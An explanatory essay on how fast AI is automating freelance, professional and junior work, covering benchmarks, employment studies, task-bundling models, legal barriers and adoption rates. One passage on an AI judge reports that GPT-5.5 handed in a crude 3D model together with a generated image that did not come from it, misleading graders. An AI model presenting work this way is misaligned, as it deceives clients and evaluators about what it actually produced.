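Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on work that usually has no automatic check. Its 240 projects, collected from freelancers on Upwork, include architectural plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

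The rates have risen very quickly. The first five figures below come from Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last three from Hinchcliffe, who took them from comparisons that Anthropic published in November 2026:

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
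| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Some of the early increase may come from better test conditions. The first agents had a budget of $30 per project. By the time of Fable 5, agents had at least $50, up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised their drafts.

The low initial scores fit the prediction that AI learns uncheckable work late, but the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year fits it less well. Checkable work may have improved even faster, but this is hard to judge because software tests and freelance projects have different scales. A rise from 70% to 90% on a programming test may be a larger or smaller improvement than a rise from 2% to 40% on freelance projects.

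The first successes also fit the theory poorly. At launch, agents did best at sound effects, logos, advertising images, reports, data retrieval and separating vocals from music. Logos may be hard to score in training because no program can decide whether one is attractive, but a client who receives one can decide in seconds.

An experiment shows why training on such projects is difficult. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened the finished files in real applications, and adjusted it so that it accepted projects from four earlier models at the same rate as people did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so people had rejected at least 65% of the projects it accepted. In one project, GPT-5.5 had made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the 3D model. A judge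 has to open the 3D file and inspect it to notice the mismatch.

People, by contrast, agreed with each other 94.4% of the time. Unlike psychiatrists, then, the experts on these projects share a standard, and the difficulty is that software can't yet apply it. Better computer-using agents could remove much of that difficulty, and developers could then train on this work.

How long a freelance project took a professional didn't predict whether AI could do it. Success rates were flat or slightly higher on longer projects. Current models can't reliably transcribe music, even though a skilled person may do it quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. Time horizons therefore describe programming much better than they describe freelance work in general.

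Scale Labs excluded projects that involve physical labour, direct contact with clients or results that take a long time to judge, such as raising a website's position in search results. The theory predicts that these projects will be hardest for AI, so the index can't show how much the excluded features matter, and it probably overstates the share of all freelance work that AI can do.

### Good scores in law and banking

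Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* includes a test of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 75.5% and Opus 5.5 scores 73.5%, although law and consulting depend on judgements that are slow to check. On the Remote Labor Index, Opus 5.5 scored only 21.3%. Neither test relies on the kind of exact answer that programming tests provide, so how easily the work can be checked probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

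Familiar tools may explain some of the difference in results. The banking and legal tasks use documents and spreadsheets, while many freelance projects use 3D design or video software. The standards also differ, since Mercor grades against experts' criteria, and work can meet most of those criteria without being good enough for a client.

Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work show how large that difference can be. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on tasks such as graphic design and planning research. A month later Hong tested newer models, and still none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

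Another reason not to read 75.5% as the share of banking or law that AI can take over is that tests like these consist of well-defined, largely self-contained tasks (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Somebody has already decided what needs doing and collected the files. A junior banker spends part of the week finding out what the client wants, and these scores are little evidence of how well AI would do that.

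### Are young workers losing jobs in the predicted order?

The best-known employment study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for about one in six American workers. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure and follows employment by age from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The August 2026 revision, summarised in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), finds that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier. The revision finds no comparable gap for older workers and no sign of widespread job loss.

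The 19% is the gap between the most and least exposed groups, not a 19% fall in employment. Employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the three least exposed. If both sets of groups had started with 1,000 young workers, they would now have 890 and 1,100, and 890 is 19% less than 1,100. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the least exposed jobs.

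Some details fit the idea that AI is taking over tasks. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring and is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mostly for assistance. The first version of the study reported that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its late-2022 peak, but the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations.

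None of this shows that the four features set the order. The study mainly uses the exposure ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, which are a poor guide to how easily a model could practise a non-physical task. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing editors, who have high general exposure and low RL scores, with power plant operators, who have the reverse. If hiring fell for young editors but not for young plant operators, general exposure would be the better guide. Tomei and Klein Teeselink have published their task scores, so anyone with suitable payroll data could make this comparison.

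The age pattern is harder to explain. New and experienced bookkeepers both reconcile ledgers, so the features of that task should affect both. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what workers know. Employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. It rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and mentoring. This explanation is closer to Polanyi's point, that we know more than we can tell, than to the idea that AI learns checkable tasks first. It does fit one condition of digital work, that the necessary information is on record.

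A simpler possibility is that firms find it easier not to hire than to dismiss staff. A firm that needs fewer bookkeepers can leave a junior post empty, even if AI is equally good at the senior bookkeeper's tasks.

AI may also be responsible for only part of the gap. The estimates shrink when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for education, some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The researchers call their findings early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. Rising interest rates and remote work don't seem to explain the gap, which kept widening after rates had peaked.

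Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who also found a decline in junior employment. An earlier note by Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cites Tucker, who found less early-career hiring in exposed industries straight after ChatGPT's release, though part of that trend may have started earlier. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, mentions similar declines in Britain and the United States beginning in 2022. A 2022 start is suspiciously early, because ChatGPT was released only at the end of November that year and few firms could have reorganised their hiring around it within weeks.

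Johnston and Makridis (2026), by contrast, found that employment grew more in sectors more exposed to AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) found practically no effect on earnings or working hours in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, accounting and law. Both studies use data that end in 2024, before agents could do long tasks, so they are weak evidence about 2026 but better evidence that AI didn't cause changes already visible in 2023.

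Limited use may also keep the effects small. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) reports that research at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found lower adoption at work than the AI industry claims. Demand can also change in ways other than shrinking. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI have larger budgets and involve more work, though both companies benefit from that conclusion.

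### Practice or published examples?

Use of AI broadly follows the RL index. In Anthropic's March 2026 data, which put programmers first, data entry keyers, who top the index, had 67% of their tasks covered. But both jobs also leave behind a great many examples that models can imitate. If published examples matter more than checking, as they may have done in software's early years, the order should look different for some kinds of work:

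| Work | If automatic checks set the order | If published examples set the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logos and advertising images | Late, because no program can score taste | Early, because the web is full of them | Among the first freelance projects that agents completed |
| Operating a computer by sight | Early, because a script can check the result | Late, because few people publish recordings of their screens | Far behind programming in 2025, then fast improvement |
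| Legal and consulting documents | Late, because good advice is slow to confirm | Fairly early, because many filings and reports are public | Scores above 70% on well-defined tasks |

The supply of published examples explains the first and third rows better than automatic checking does. The second row fits both explanations, since a shortage of examples could account for the slow start and practice with automatic checks for the rapid improvement. One reading of all three rows is that imitating examples largely determines how good a model is at first, and automatic checking affects how quickly it then improves.

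Financial incentives complicate both explanations. Payroll clerks and data entry keyers score higher on the RL index than computing occupations do on average, yet AI companies have put far more visible effort into programming agents. Tomei and Klein Teeselink acknowledge that low pay weakens the business case for automating some high-scoring jobs. A clerk's work may therefore be easier for AI to learn than a programmer's but still attract less investment.

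## Why can a field change slowly even when AI can do its tasks?

Firms may leave work to people after AI has learned to do it because pay is low, but also because tasks depend on one another, automation has set-up costs, laws reserve some steps for people, and firms and their customers can be slow to change. Any of these could affect which fields change first, but a score for how easily AI could learn a task doesn't measure them.

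### The hours that remain

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and AI takes over 32 of them, doing that work instantly. She still needs 8 hours to produce what used to take her a week, so her output can rise at most fivefold. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of the work *m* times as fast, output per worker rises by a factor of

*1 / (1 − s + s/m)*

With *s* at 80%, making that work ten times as fast raises output about 3.6-fold, and no amount of extra speed can raise it more than fivefold. Raising *s* to 90% lifts the limit to tenfold. Once AI does most of a job quickly, further progress depends mainly on the tasks it doesn't do.

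Programming may already show this effect. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) cites research on 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. The formula predicts this result if writing code took up about a quarter of the work, which is plausible because earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding. The calculation is rough, because agents may write longer code for the same feature.

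Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They argue that AI has greatly reduced the work of building, but that the other two parts will remain hard to automate even as models improve. Once AI can make a decision, they say, that decision no longer gives a company an advantage, and people move on to higher-level ones. This argument may be right but is hard to test, because it could remain true however many decisions AI took over.

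### When one weak task spoils the rest

The calculation above treats tasks as separate. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which the quality of each task affects the value of all the others. The name refers to the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which the economist Michael Kremer used in 1993 to describe production where one bad part can ruin the whole. In such a job, output is the product of the tasks' qualities:

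*Q = q<sub>1</sub> × q<sub>2</sub> × … × q<sub>n</sub>*

Suppose a lawsuit involves five tasks, and the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each task. The lawyer does four of them at 0.9, but her cross-examination is only 0.5, so the result is about 0.33. If AI did the other four perfectly, the result would rise to 0.5. Improving only the cross-examination to 0.9 would instead raise the result from 0.33 to 0.59.

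Automation also gives the worker more time for whatever she still does. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains the model with a worker who divides her time equally among her tasks, and whose quality at each one is proportional to the time she spends on it. If she has five tasks, and a machine does each one exactly as well as she originally did, the results are:

| Tasks automated | Output per worker | Change from the latest task |
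|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | – |
| 1 | 2.44 | +1.44 |
| 2 | 4.63 | +2.19 |
| 3 | 6.25 | +1.62 |
| 4 | 5.00 | −1.25 |

Once three tasks are automated, the worker does each of her last two at 2.5 times its original quality. Automating a fourth task with a machine that only matches her original standard therefore lowers output.

The table also shows why a firm can end up automating several tasks at once. Suppose the original output is worth $100 an hour and a machine costs $160 an hour for each task. Automating one task adds $144 an hour, which is less than the machine costs, but automating two adds $363 and costs $320. If the price of a machine fell gradually from $200, the firm would automate nothing until the price reached about $181, and would then automate two tasks together.

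Partial automation can raise pay because the worker's remaining tasks become more valuable. But in Agglomerations, Gans cautions that the effect on pay is less predictable once full automation becomes a credible alternative. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, cites research by the economist Luis Garicano and his co-authors, who found that productivity rises most when firms break jobs apart, but that this can lower wages. Everyone who used to do the automated task then competes for the remaining work.

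The model probably overestimates the benefit of extra time. A lawyer who spends five times as long on a strategy will rarely produce one that is five times as good.

There is some evidence that tasks are automated in bundles. Demirer and colleagues find that AI is more likely to do a step in a process if it also does the neighbouring ones. *Workflows and Automation* suggests another reason for bundling, that doing one task can make people better at related ones. An auditor who stops looking at routine invoices may get worse at spotting suspicious ones, so her firm may keep her doing both. Automating the first few tasks in a bundle therefore adds little to output, while automating the rest adds more.

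AI could automate simple jobs before complicated ones, even if it is better at the complicated work, because the tasks in a complicated job depend on each other. Garicano calls truck driving a "clean" job because it is close to a single task, with other people loading the truck and planning the route. A bank's relationship manager has a "messy" job because she needs to understand the research on a client's finances when she meets the client, even though AI can do that research well. Imas similarly considers truck drivers more at risk than management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. AI could still take over most of a consultant's data analysis long before it replaces the consultant.

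### Why large occupations may come first

The number of tasks in a job also affects how much a firm will invest in automating it. In Imas's example, a firm that spends $10 million to automate a task can save the workers' whole salaries if it is the only task they still do, but must keep the workers if 19 others remain. A reader of the article warned that a job with many tasks may therefore look increasingly secure while AI learns nearly all of them elsewhere, then disappear suddenly when only one is left to automate.

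Developers also have more reason to automate occupations with many workers, because they can spread the set-up costs over more users. Suppose a developer would have to spend $50 million on training environments and connections to a profession's software, and the finished system would save $2,000 per worker each year after the costs of running and checking it. Even if customers paid the developer everything they saved, 25,000 workers would have to use the system for the developer to break even in one year. That would be 2.5% of a million bookkeepers. If the profession had only 2,000 workers, as ship-salvage law might, breaking even would take twelve and a half years even if all of them used the system.

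High pay can make up for some of this disadvantage. If the system saved each salvage lawyer $20,000 a year, the savings across all 2,000 would cover the cost in 15 months. More general models could help even more. If a model could already do most of what the job required, and adapting it cost only $1 million, the developer could break even in a year at the original $2,000 saving with only a quarter of the lawyers using it. The size of a field should therefore matter less as models need less preparation for each new kind of work.

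Each firm has set-up costs, because it has to connect the system to its records, retrain staff and change how they work. Telephone companies faced a similar problem with automatic switching, which at first was profitable only in larger markets. Lashkari and colleagues project that by 2035, 23% of American firms, with 60% of employment, will have automated some work using computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. This implies that large firms will adopt it well before small ones.

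In the paper's May 2026 version, scale accounts for about 63% of the variation between tasks in AI's advantage over labour. An earlier draft put the share at roughly three-quarters, so the figure depends on the details of the model. The estimate is for vision systems that need special training, and it may be too high for agents that can start work with a few written instructions.

### Who has to sign?

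Some laws require a person to take a particular step, however well AI could do it:

- **Law:** Rule 11 of the American Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing in a federal civil case, unless the party has no lawyer and signs personally.
- **Medicine:** Under the American Mammography Quality Standards Act, physicians who interpret mammograms must have a medical licence and special training, and each report must name the physician responsible.
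- **Auditing:** Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, when a firm audits a company, an individual called the senior statutory auditor must sign the report in his or her own name.

Under these rules, AI can still prepare the filing, mark suspicious areas on the mammogram or test the company's accounts. The rules reserve the final step for a responsible person, and how much human work remains depends on how long that person needs to review the rest.

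West (2025) argues in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* that the law prohibits patients from using AI in place of a human radiologist. If so, continued demand for radiologists, a common example of AI failing to replace experts, is weak evidence about jobs without such protection. The law also treats similar tasks differently. Understanding AI's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* mentions that American regulators have cleared a few systems to work without a physician reading the image, including IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

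The cost of liability insurance can delay automation even where the law allows it. Suppose an insurer knows that one in 1,000 engineering reports signed by a person leads to a $1 million claim. It needs to charge about $1,000 per report to cover those claims. The insurer has no claims record for AI reports that nobody reviewed, so it might assume a rate of one in 200 and charge $5,000. An engineering firm would then pay $4,000 more per report to insure work done by AI alone, even if the AI were just as reliable. Claims data could bring the price down, but few firms will use AI alone and generate that data while the insurance is so expensive.

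Because of legal barriers, AI would automate software, translation and consulting before medicine, auditing and court work, even if it were equally good at all of them. These barriers can change quickly. The EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk uses of AI, but an amendment has postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Garicano argues that clean jobs are protected mostly by regulation, so truck driving could change especially fast if the rules were relaxed.

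### Why buying the technology is not enough

In earlier research that Owens also describes, Garicano and Paul Heaton studied American police departments that adopted computerised crime mapping in the 1990s and 2000s. Departments that only installed the technology saw no improvement in crime rates or the number of crimes they solved. Departments benefited when they also deployed officers differently and held commanders responsible for results.

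Giving employees an AI assistant can have similarly limited effects. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 7,137 workers in 66 organisations. Those who actively used the assistant spent about two hours less a week on email, but the researchers did not detect wider changes in which tasks people did. Employees can write emails faster without anyone's permission, but they usually can't abolish a meeting or change who approves a budget.

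Firms may also struggle to turn extra output into something useful. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation whose AI-generated code grew from about 4 million lines a year to a projected 15 million a month, a 45-fold increase. The organisation could not work out how much the extra code was worth.

Customers may also prefer that people do the work, though this protects only work that customers can see. A client who insists on meeting her litigator may not care whether a person or AI searched the documents. The preference could weaken as customers get used to AI or see how much less it costs. It seems most likely to last where human attention is part of what people are paying for, as in therapy.

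### Can cheaper work mean more workers?

When AI makes a service cheaper, people may buy more of it. If output per worker rises by a factor of *g* and the price falls in proportion, the number of workers changes by a factor of

*g<sup>e − 1</sup>*

where *e* is the elasticity of demand, a measure of how strongly purchases respond to price. Take a field with 1,000 workers whose output per worker rises fivefold. If *e* is 0.5, the field needs only about 450 of them. If *e* is 1, it still needs 1,000, and if *e* is 1.5, it needs more than 2,200. In practice the price usually falls by less, because firms have other costs and may keep some of the savings as profit.

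Narayanan and Kapoor compare farming with software. Mechanisation greatly reduced the number of farmers because people can eat only so much. The amount of software, however, has grown a millionfold, and programming jobs in America have grown from almost none around 1950 to millions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper code to create more work for software engineers. But past growth doesn't guarantee that demand will keep up with AI. They cite research by Federal Reserve economists which found that employment of software engineers is still growing, but more slowly than it would without AI.

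Rising demand can make a field look slow to change even when its tasks are changing quickly, as in radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists are in short supply, partly because an ageing population needs more scans. Radiologists' other duties and the law also protect their jobs, so we can't tell from radiology how much each cause matters.

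### Is adoption slow or fast?

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, made a broader case for slow change before the same authors presented the decide-build-deliver argument. It predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, because better models have an effect only after companies turn them into products, people adopt those products, and institutions adapt.

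One example is a tool that the medical software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already begun to make. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to introduce such tools slowly.

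The main historical comparison is electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and production lines. AI may require less rebuilding, since agents can already use much of the software that firms own. But the police departments also had working computers and still needed to reorganise.

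The evidence for fast adoption is also strong. According to Chicago Booth Review, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people surveyed in May 2026 used generative AI at work or in their personal lives. Only a quarter of those users, or about 16% of everyone surveyed, used it every day. Some surveys of use at work show growth towards 50%, but another shows a decline.

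These findings partly measure different things. According to the 2025 essay, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Counting users can therefore overstate how fast adoption is. Counting the hours people spend with AI can now understate it, because agents can work unattended. If an employee spends ten minutes instructing an agent that then works for six hours, only the ten minutes count. A better measure would be the share of finished tasks that AI did, but general surveys of users don't collect it.

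Software is the hardest case for the prediction of slow change, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI adoption there has been "exceptionally rapid". They argue that most other professions will be better protected, because software has very few regulatory barriers. This seems right for medicine and auditing, but less so for tax preparation. Most American states don't require a licence to prepare tax returns for a fee, the work has fewer interdependent tasks than software engineering, and a household needs only one federal return a year, however cheap returns become. Tax preparers could therefore lose jobs faster than software engineers, even though AI reached software first.
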